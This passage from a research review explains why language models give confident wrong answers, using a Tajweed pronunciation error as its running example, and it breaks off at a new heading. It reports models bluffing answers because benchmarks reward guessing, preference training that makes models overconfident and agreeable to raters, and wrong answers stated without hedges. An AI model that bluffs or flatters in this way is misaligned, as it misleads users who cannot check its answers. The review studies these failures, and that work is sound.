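A language model begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this stage can lead to false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. They argue that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

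Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If the probability is above a certain threshold, the statement counts as valid. An error above the threshold gets the wrong label, and it is also a sentence that the model is fairly likely to produce. This link gives the inequality

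err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is 1/|E|. It is the difference between how often the training text and the model's own output land above it.

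Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, the model could imitate the text better just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

The inequality matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone work out the next person's. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

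err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, N is the number of training examples, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and sr is the *singleton rate*, the share of examples whose fact appears only once. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20% of these statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With perfect calibration (δ = 0), the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. With one million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%.

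The singletons indicate how many facts are missing from the training data, though they are not necessarily the facts that the model gets wrong. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has roughly a one-in-five chance of belonging to a new species. The mathematician Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts that a model has never seen.

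A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it doesn't imitate the training text, so its δ is large. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining. Later training could teach a chatbot to abstain, though they argue that tests are usually scored in a way that rewards guessing.

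*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls hallucination inevitable for every model. Its proof lists all possible models and, for each one, defines the correct answer to some question as something other than the model's output, so even "I don't know" would count as wrong. The proof shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but it gives no reason to expect a mistake about *dunyā*.

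### How far the bound applies to Tajweed

The exceptions to merging differ from birthdays because there are only four words, many manuals list them, and one condition covers them all. A model that has learned the condition can apply it even to a word it has never seen. The singleton rate for these exceptions and the lower bound on errors are therefore probably both close to zero.

The bound also becomes useless when a question has few possible answers. A vowelless n has four possible treatments, three of them wrong, so the term 2/|E| is 2/3. The bound would be negative even if 60% of the training examples were singletons.

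For multiple-choice questions, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

C is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest share of test items that any model of the same type could mislabel. The paper's example is an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot use the "She" or "He" at the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of", because the pronoun is more than two words back. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

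The same calculation applies to a program that uses only the n and the next letter. It cannot distinguish *dunyā*, where the n stays clear, from *fa-man yaʿmal*, where the n merges. If questions about the two cases are equally common, the program gets at least half of them wrong. Basharat and Amin's program had this problem because it did not check where words ended. A modern chatbot receives the whole question, including the spaces, so its opt could be close to zero.

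The argument about singletons probably does apply to some details around Tajweed, such as the names in one teacher's chain of transmission or a minor commentator's opinion. Errors about the rule itself must have a different explanation.

### Stored but hard to recall

Rarity can cause errors even when a fact appears more than once in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents it was trained on. *Long-tail knowledge* means facts that each appear in only a few documents. Larger models did better on such facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions well.

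More recent models still show the pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

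For 16 models whose size they knew, Smith and colleagues fitted the curve

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the brackets, while having ten times as many works adds 0.46. On this curve, a model ten times larger can therefore make up for a topic being over 1,000 times rarer. But Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

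These figures are correlations, and the number of scholarly works is only a stand-in for how much training text covers a topic. References are also arbitrary facts, while a recitation rule has a pattern.

A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from encyclopedia articles. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it fill in the missing piece or answer a question about the fact. They then asked about the fact without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without *thinking* (working text a model writes before its answer) they failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

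Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Thinking narrowed that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text, but 74% when the question reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues offered answer options, reversed questions were no harder.

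The experiment did not include pronunciation rules, but if the same holds for Tajweed, it would explain how a chatbot could list the four exceptions in one conversation and wrongly merge the n of *dunyā* in another. Manuals usually state the rule and then list the words that break it, so a model could complete that list perfectly. A learner starts from the word and asks for the rule, which is the harder direction.

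### When a common pattern overrides an exception

The wrong answer about *dunyā* states the common part of the merging rule correctly but applies it to a word where it does not hold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this kind of error *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It occurs when one part of a question outweighs another and the model combines true facts into a false statement.

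*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named the politician Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". The group also trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, so that they could control exactly how often each pattern appeared. The patterns came in pairs that shared most of their tokens and differed in a short part that determined the correct continuation. In each pair, one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other.

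The researchers measured how often a model gave the common continuation where the rare one was correct, relative to how often it got the common pattern right. This error rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio between the two patterns, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 raised it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. It also rose when the part that distinguished the patterns was shorter relative to the rest. Since the training data contained no false statements, the imbalance alone could cause errors.

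*Dunyā* has both features. The n merges into a following y in many phrases but stays clear in only a few words, and the two cases differ only in whether a space separates the letters. Overshadowing is therefore a plausible explanation for the wrong answer, though nobody has tested it on this rule.

#### An experiment with Japanese verbs

The closest experimental parallel is a study of Japanese grammar, *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (Zhang, 2026), which trained two kinds of small model to form the past tense of 3,958 verbs. Verbs like *taberu*, "to eat", replace *-ru* with *-ta*, giving *tabeta*. But 37 verbs that also end in *-eru* need a doubled t. The past tense of *akirekaeru*, "to be utterly amazed", is *akirekaetta*, and the typical mistake was to follow the common pattern and produce *akirekaeta*.

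Both kinds of model got about 97% of verbs right on average but did badly on this group. The 37 verbs made up 0.9% of the data but accounted for 16 of one model's 53 errors and 22 of the other's 51. When Zhang removed the group from the data, accuracy rose by 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because the hardest verbs were removed from the test as well as from training. The result is therefore better evidence of where the models fail than of whether the rare verbs interfere with learning the others.

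Rarity seems to matter more than irregularity. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of regular and irregular verbs. The models did poorly on whichever class was in the minority, even when it was the regular one. All these models are far smaller than a chatbot and learned only verb forms, so their error rates do not apply to chatbots.

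#### Does scale cure it?

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found more overshadowing in the larger ones. They attribute this to larger models generalising more strongly from common patterns and compressing away the rare ones.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) complicate this result in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They followed models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training and measured overshadowing after each pass through the data. It started earlier in larger models but disappeared faster. At first, most of the error came from the common pattern, so training mainly reduced that error. Once the model had learned the pattern, rare cases made up more of the error, and training began to correct them. A larger model can therefore look better or worse than a smaller one depending on when training stops.

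Today's leading models are far larger than those in either experiment. The studies of long-tail facts suggest that scale generally helps with rare knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, also reports better average performance but persistent failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge. These findings don't establish how often a current chatbot would apply a common rule to a rare exception.

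### Missing an exception with the rule at hand

A model may overlook an exception even when it is given the rule. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the full text of a rule and asked whether it applied to a particular case. They work for Aethis, a company that sells software for applying rules, so they have an interest in showing that language models apply rules badly.

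The leading models made no mistakes on one set of 43 cases that had several routes to eligibility but no nested exceptions. They did make mistakes with rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft certification. Simpson and colleagues then ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. When they repeated the test in April, it got most of those cases right, although the model's name had not changed.

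Telling the model to consider each exemption separately lowered its accuracy from 90% to 65%. It wrongly refused an exemption to four people instead of seven, but it now granted 20 exemptions that did not apply. A learner who tells a chatbot to watch for exceptions could likewise be wrongly told to keep the n clear in *fa-man yaʿmal*.

*ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, includes cases with documented exceptions to professional rules. In 3.5% of responses, models followed the default rule when an exception applied, and in 1.3% they invoked an exception that did not apply. Both mistakes were uncommon. The answer about *dunyā* contains the first, more frequent one.

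The merging rule also has nested exceptions. For example, the n at the opening of chapter 68 is pronounced clearly even though the next word begins with a w. A chatbot could still misapply such a rule even after finding the right page, but these experiments tested laws and professional rules, not recitation.

### Errors in the sources

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text, but real text contains mistakes. Mohsin and colleagues put the error rate in training data at 2–3%. This general figure is a poor guide to the error rate in Tajweed texts, some of which come from trained scholars and others from anonymous websites.

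Errors in sources can look plausible. In November 2026, a popular online encyclopedia's article on Tajweed gave the dates of the poet who wrote the *Shāṭibiyya*, the poem on the readings, as 1320–1388. Those are the dates of Abū Isḥāq al-Shāṭibī, a scholar of Islamic law. The poem is by al-Qāsim ibn Fīrruh al-Shāṭibī, who died in 1194. Both men are called al-Shāṭibī, which means "from Xàtiva", a town in eastern Spain. The same article correctly says that merging happens only between two words, so a reader who checked the rule there would have good reason to trust the rest.

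Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models repeated errors from their training data. A chatbot might repeat this one, or look up the article and cite it as a source. It could also confuse the two men without having processed the article, by combining true facts about people with the same name. The wrong answer would be the same in each case, so a reader could not tell from the wording whether the source or the model was at fault.

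### Sources that describe different readings

Manuals for different readings give different instructions, as with the hum in *fa-man yaʿmal*. If a web page does not name its reading, a model has little evidence of which instructions belong together.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, from memory, on 1,094 questions to which reliable sources give different answers. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions. It gave only some of them for 45.3%, and for 2.4% it gave none or included a wrong one.

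Models tended to give the more common account. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a large collection of web text, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. The more documents supported the less common account, the more often models mentioned both. Thinking helped some models considerably, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points. It slightly lowered the share in the smallest models of one family, and it sometimes led a model to treat one account as the consensus and drop the other.

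For recitation, this suggests that a chatbot will often give the Hafs rule and leave out the others.

Blending details from different readings or routes is a separate error. The experiment by Pan and colleagues shows only that models leave accounts out. The work on overshadowing shows that models can combine true statements into a false one, so it is reasonable to guess that they also blend readings or routes.

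### Letters, tokens and vowel marks

Tokens are often longer than one letter, which can make spelling hard for a model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1. A model may receive the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K instead of eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

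Arabic could bring an extra difficulty. Computers store a vowel mark, or the small sign over a clear n, as a separate character after the letter it belongs to. These marks can change how a word divides into tokens, and much Arabic text leaves them out. A model might therefore make poor use of the sign that shows the n of *dunyā* is clear, though this is only an extrapolation from an English spelling test.

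The way text is divided into tokens probably doesn't explain the mistake in *dunyā*. Most tokenization methods preserve word boundaries, so a model that receives *dunyā* as one word has the information it needs to keep the n clear. Tokenization is a more plausible cause of errors when a learner pastes in a fully marked verse and asks how to recite every n, because the model then has to find each n and the letters next to it.

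## Why wrong answers sound certain

A common pattern may lead a model to merge the n of *dunyā*, but that doesn't explain why it gives the wrong answer without an "I think", or why it doesn't answer "I don't know" instead. The way developers score their models may be part of the reason.

### Guessing pays

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a better expected score whenever p is above 0.

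Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no information about the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about 10 right and scores about 70, since the 30 wrong answers lose no points.

Kalai and colleagues compare an AI's confident wrong answers to a student's bluffs in an exam. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

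*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, shows how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so a test can influence a model's behaviour even if nobody trains the model on it directly.

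### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make errors cost something. Let a right answer earn 1 point, abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, which the 2025 version of the paper misprints as 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so it is worth giving. At 60%, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. In the example of 100 questions, the model that guesses now scores 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

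Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions: the question itself should state the scoring rule, a practice they call an *open rubric*, and developers should do this in their main tests instead of relying on separate tests of hallucination.

They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple filter against hallucination. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the filter lowered all four models' scores, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated a penalty of one point per error, the filter raised all four scores, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

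The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no filter, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

This scoring rule does not distinguish between confident and hedged answers. It counts each response as right, wrong or an abstention, so "The n merges" and "I think the n merges" lose the same number of points when wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and write that tests should ideally account for such hedges. They also note that real users rarely specify a confidence threshold.

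### Abstaining without following the rule

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the proposal on smaller models. The main experiment used 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

The threshold itself had little effect. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the instruction, it fell by 5.5 points.

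Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right and asked whether they would give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. Models that often abstain may therefore be reacting to the prompt's wording rather than taking into account their chance of being right. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also changed their abstention rates by less than five points when the threshold rose. The much larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so Moon's result may not apply to leading chatbots.

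*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and identifies a further limit. The rule gives a model a reason to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but it does not ensure that the model can estimate how likely that is.

### Training on human preferences

After pretraining, developers usually train a chatbot on people's judgements. In a common method, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely.

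A rater who has never studied Tajweed can judge only by style when choosing between "The n merges into the y" and "I think the n merges, but check with a teacher". If raters tend to pick the confident answer, the chatbot will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it here is indirect. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) review research showing that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and that five deployed assistants systematically tended to agree with users. An answer can therefore please a rater and still be wrong. Mohsin and colleagues argue that reward models, which learn to predict raters' preferences, also discourage assistants from declining to answer.

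Other evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred answers.

Moon could compare the stages of training more closely because the developers of the four models had published a version from each stage. The models first learned from example answers and then from preferences. From the first stage to the second, overconfidence rose in all four models, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

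A single adjustment that flattens a model's probabilities removed most of the difference between the stages. Preference training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without making them much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But these are probabilities for options such as A or B, and a model could become overconfident in them without changing the tone of its prose.

### When a familiar name switches off refusal

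Some models have an internal mechanism for refusing questions about things they do not recognise. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity inside a model that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Artificially strengthening these patterns could make the model refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent details about names it did not.

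Researchers found the patterns in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the same patterns controlled refusal in the chat version. Chat training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism. These models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, refuse by default, and recognising a name suppresses the refusal.

A model can recognise a name without having the requested detail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name can switch off the model's refusal to answer even though it lacks the fact.

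*Dunyā* is a very common word, and a question about it may also contain familiar terms such as "Tajweed" and *idghām*. These familiar words could have the same effect and produce an answer where a more obscure question would have produced "I don't know". This is a guess, since the experiments concerned facts about names, not pronunciation rules.

Other models seem to work the opposite way. In the small models studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), answering is the default, and a wrong answer is a normal attempt made without the needed fact. A search through 32,768 internal features found one that produces the opening of a refusal but none that marks an answer as invented. The difference from Gemma 2 appears to come from training after pretraining.

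Models vary in a similar way. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that many models refused to answer when asked about little-known names, while one group always wrote a confident-looking biography.

### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge when nobody asks them to. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form missing a key reference. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The expected answer stayed the same.

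Two of the researchers rated the replies. They counted words such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but not weaker qualifications such as "likely" or "generally". The specimen's "The n therefore merges into the y" would count as unhedged.

The table gives the results as percentages. Selective risk is the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

| Model | Asked for the missing reference or declined | Selective risk, complete questions | Selective risk, incomplete questions | Wrong answers without a hedge |
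|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1 | 41.7 | 60.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4 | 38.6 | 50.0 | 60.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 35.9 | 34.5 | 50.5 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 82.5 |
| All five | 33.7 | 39.1 | 52.0 | 75.3 |

When the reference was missing, the models guessed about two-thirds of the time, and more than half of these guesses were wrong. The wording gave readers little warning, since wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models stated what they had assumed or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

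A question about Tajweed that doesn't name a reading is similarly incomplete, and a chatbot that behaves like these models will seldom say which reading it has assumed.

#### What an AUROC of 0.56 means

Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

Sadi and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well an answer's wording identifies errors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

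The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a random wrong answer is paired with a random right one, the chance that only the wrong one is hedged is 0.247 × 0.889 ≈ 0.22, and the chance that only the right one is hedged is 0.111 × 0.753 ≈ 0.08. The other 70% of pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Sadi and colleagues also separated out emphatic answers, with words such as "definitely", and got 0.56. Hedges are only slightly better than chance at marking errors, mainly because most answers, right or wrong, have none.

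#### Specialist questions

The models got 57.4% of their attempted answers wrong on specialist questions and 34.0% on general ones. The gap was 21 to 25 percentage points for every model.

This is weaker evidence about narrow fields than it seems, because 34 of the 64 specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a test designed to catch models repeating common human falsehoods. Those questions are tricky but not necessarily obscure. Most of the others are about clinical knowledge. Some questions also referred to answer options that the models weren't given. Excluding these lowers the error rates to 54.5% and 28.6%, but the gap remains.

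#### Limits of the study

None of the five models is among the strongest now available. They also ran with thinking off or at its lowest setting, and with instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

Classifying the replies was also difficult. The two raters agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and scored the wording again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the team reclassified 247 replies as abstentions before the final analysis. The 75.3% figure is therefore a rough guide to these models under these conditions.

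### Doubt that never reaches the wording

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that better scoring cannot eliminate hallucination because a model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, a model produces "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, when the context resembles its training text.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report experiments that count against the strong form of this argument. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer it chose. GPT-4o got 63.7% right, and these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. That is far above the 0.56 for hedges, though the models and question types were different.

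They then added an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mainly those where it had given its answer a low probability. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly.

To test whether such signals cause abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, 80.9% of the same model's wrong answers had no hedge. The model evidently has an internal signal of doubt that can control whether it answers, but little of that doubt shows in its ordinary prose.

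The prompt favoured abstention by including a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. A learner asking about *dunyā* would be unlikely to add such a warning.

The models also used the signal imperfectly. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to answer whenever it was more than 10% confident. Each question had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, yet Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions.

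### Errors that a model repeats

An internal signal of doubt is useful only if the model's wrong answers come with some doubt. Asking the same question several times can reveal that doubt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because the dates differed, even someone who didn't know that his birthday is in autumn could see that the answers were guesses.

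*Semantic entropy* turns this check into a number. A program collects several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If five out of ten answers say that the n of *dunyā* merges and five say that it stays clear, H is 1. If all ten say that it merges, H is 0, exactly as it would be if all ten were right. As Müller and colleagues point out, such methods detect inconsistency, so they miss errors that a model makes every time.

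Models can make confident errors even when they have stored the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which the wrong answer had high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of the wrong answers models gave despite having the relevant knowledge came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. Many right answers came with low certainty. *Incentives or Ontology?* reasonably argues that rewarding abstention will not help with high-certainty errors if the model's own signals favour the wrong answer.

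A mistake about *dunyā* could well be of this kind. If the common pattern of merging outweighs the exception, a model may make the same mistake every time, much as Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its mistakes in Simpson and colleagues' reruns. The filter that Kalai and colleagues tested abstains only when two answers disagree, so it would not catch such an error. A learner who asked again to check would get *duyyā* a second time and might take the agreement as confirmation.

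## Why non-experts miss the errors

A learner who doesn't know the rule has to judge the answer about *dunyā* by other features. The answer reads smoothly, uses the right Arabic terms, explains each step and never contradicts itself, and a correct answer about *fa-man yaʿmal* would do the same.

Researchers have tested how people judge chatbots' answers about medicine, science, trivia and programming, though apparently not about recitation.

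### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from ten subjects, from high school to professional exam level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, with 122 participants, the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations.

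The participants' estimates were only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same test, so much of the information about which answers were doubtful never reached the reader.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a more reliable chatbot could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions explains the low AUROC less well, since the models' own probabilities had a much higher AUROC on the same questions.

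People who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging answers about it. With GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right scored 0.600, and the others scored 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Self-rated knowledge is different from training, but the result is still relevant to a fluent Arabic speaker who feels qualified to judge an answer about Arabic sounds without having studied Tajweed.

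### Length and terminology

A second experiment, with 179 of the 301 participants, varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version replaced the explanation with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at spotting errors. Across the three models, the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence.

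The wrong answer about *dunyā* is 61 words long. "Say *duyyā*" makes the same error in two words, but the longer version would probably convince more people.

Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". That helps only if the model writes such a phrase, and in the tests by Sadi and colleagues, three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge.

Technical terms are a poor guide to accuracy for a different reason. A learner who looks up the terms in the answer about *dunyā*, including *yarmalūn*, will find them all in the manuals. But a model that has processed text about Tajweed can use the right terms and still misapply the rule. The effect of terminology on readers is less certain than that of length, because Steyvers and colleagues did not vary it separately. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch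 and Oca, 2026) describes a study of programming answers that provides weak evidence of an effect. More than half of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and participants missed the errors nearly 40% of the time. They often preferred ChatGPT's answers to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

### Medical answers

Easy-to-read answers can also mislead non-experts. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on a health website and asked GPT-3 to answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Three groups of about 100 people without medical expertise then judged a selection of the doctors' answers, GPT-3's more accurate answers and its less accurate ones.

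The first group tried to tell whether a doctor or a program had written each answer, and was right about half the time. The second group judged the answers without knowing who wrote them. All the scores in the table except those in the first row are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, more accurate | GPT-3, less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
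| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not they were accurate. They also trusted its less accurate answers about as much as the doctors'. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its answer sounds sensible and even cautious, but it doesn't correct the patient's mistaken assumption that the surgery treats this condition.

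The physicians could rate an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and three "maybes" were enough to put it in the less accurate group, so the 87% is not the share of people who believed a false answer. The physicians also appear to have known that a program had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source, they rated GPT-3's answers and the doctors' about equally accurate. Some of the "less accurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable.

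The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and GPT-3 is an old model. The finding about understanding is probably the most useful one for recitation. People can find an answer clearer than an expert's even if it is no more accurate, and an explanation of merging is easier to follow when it leaves out the exception.

### Consistency as a clue

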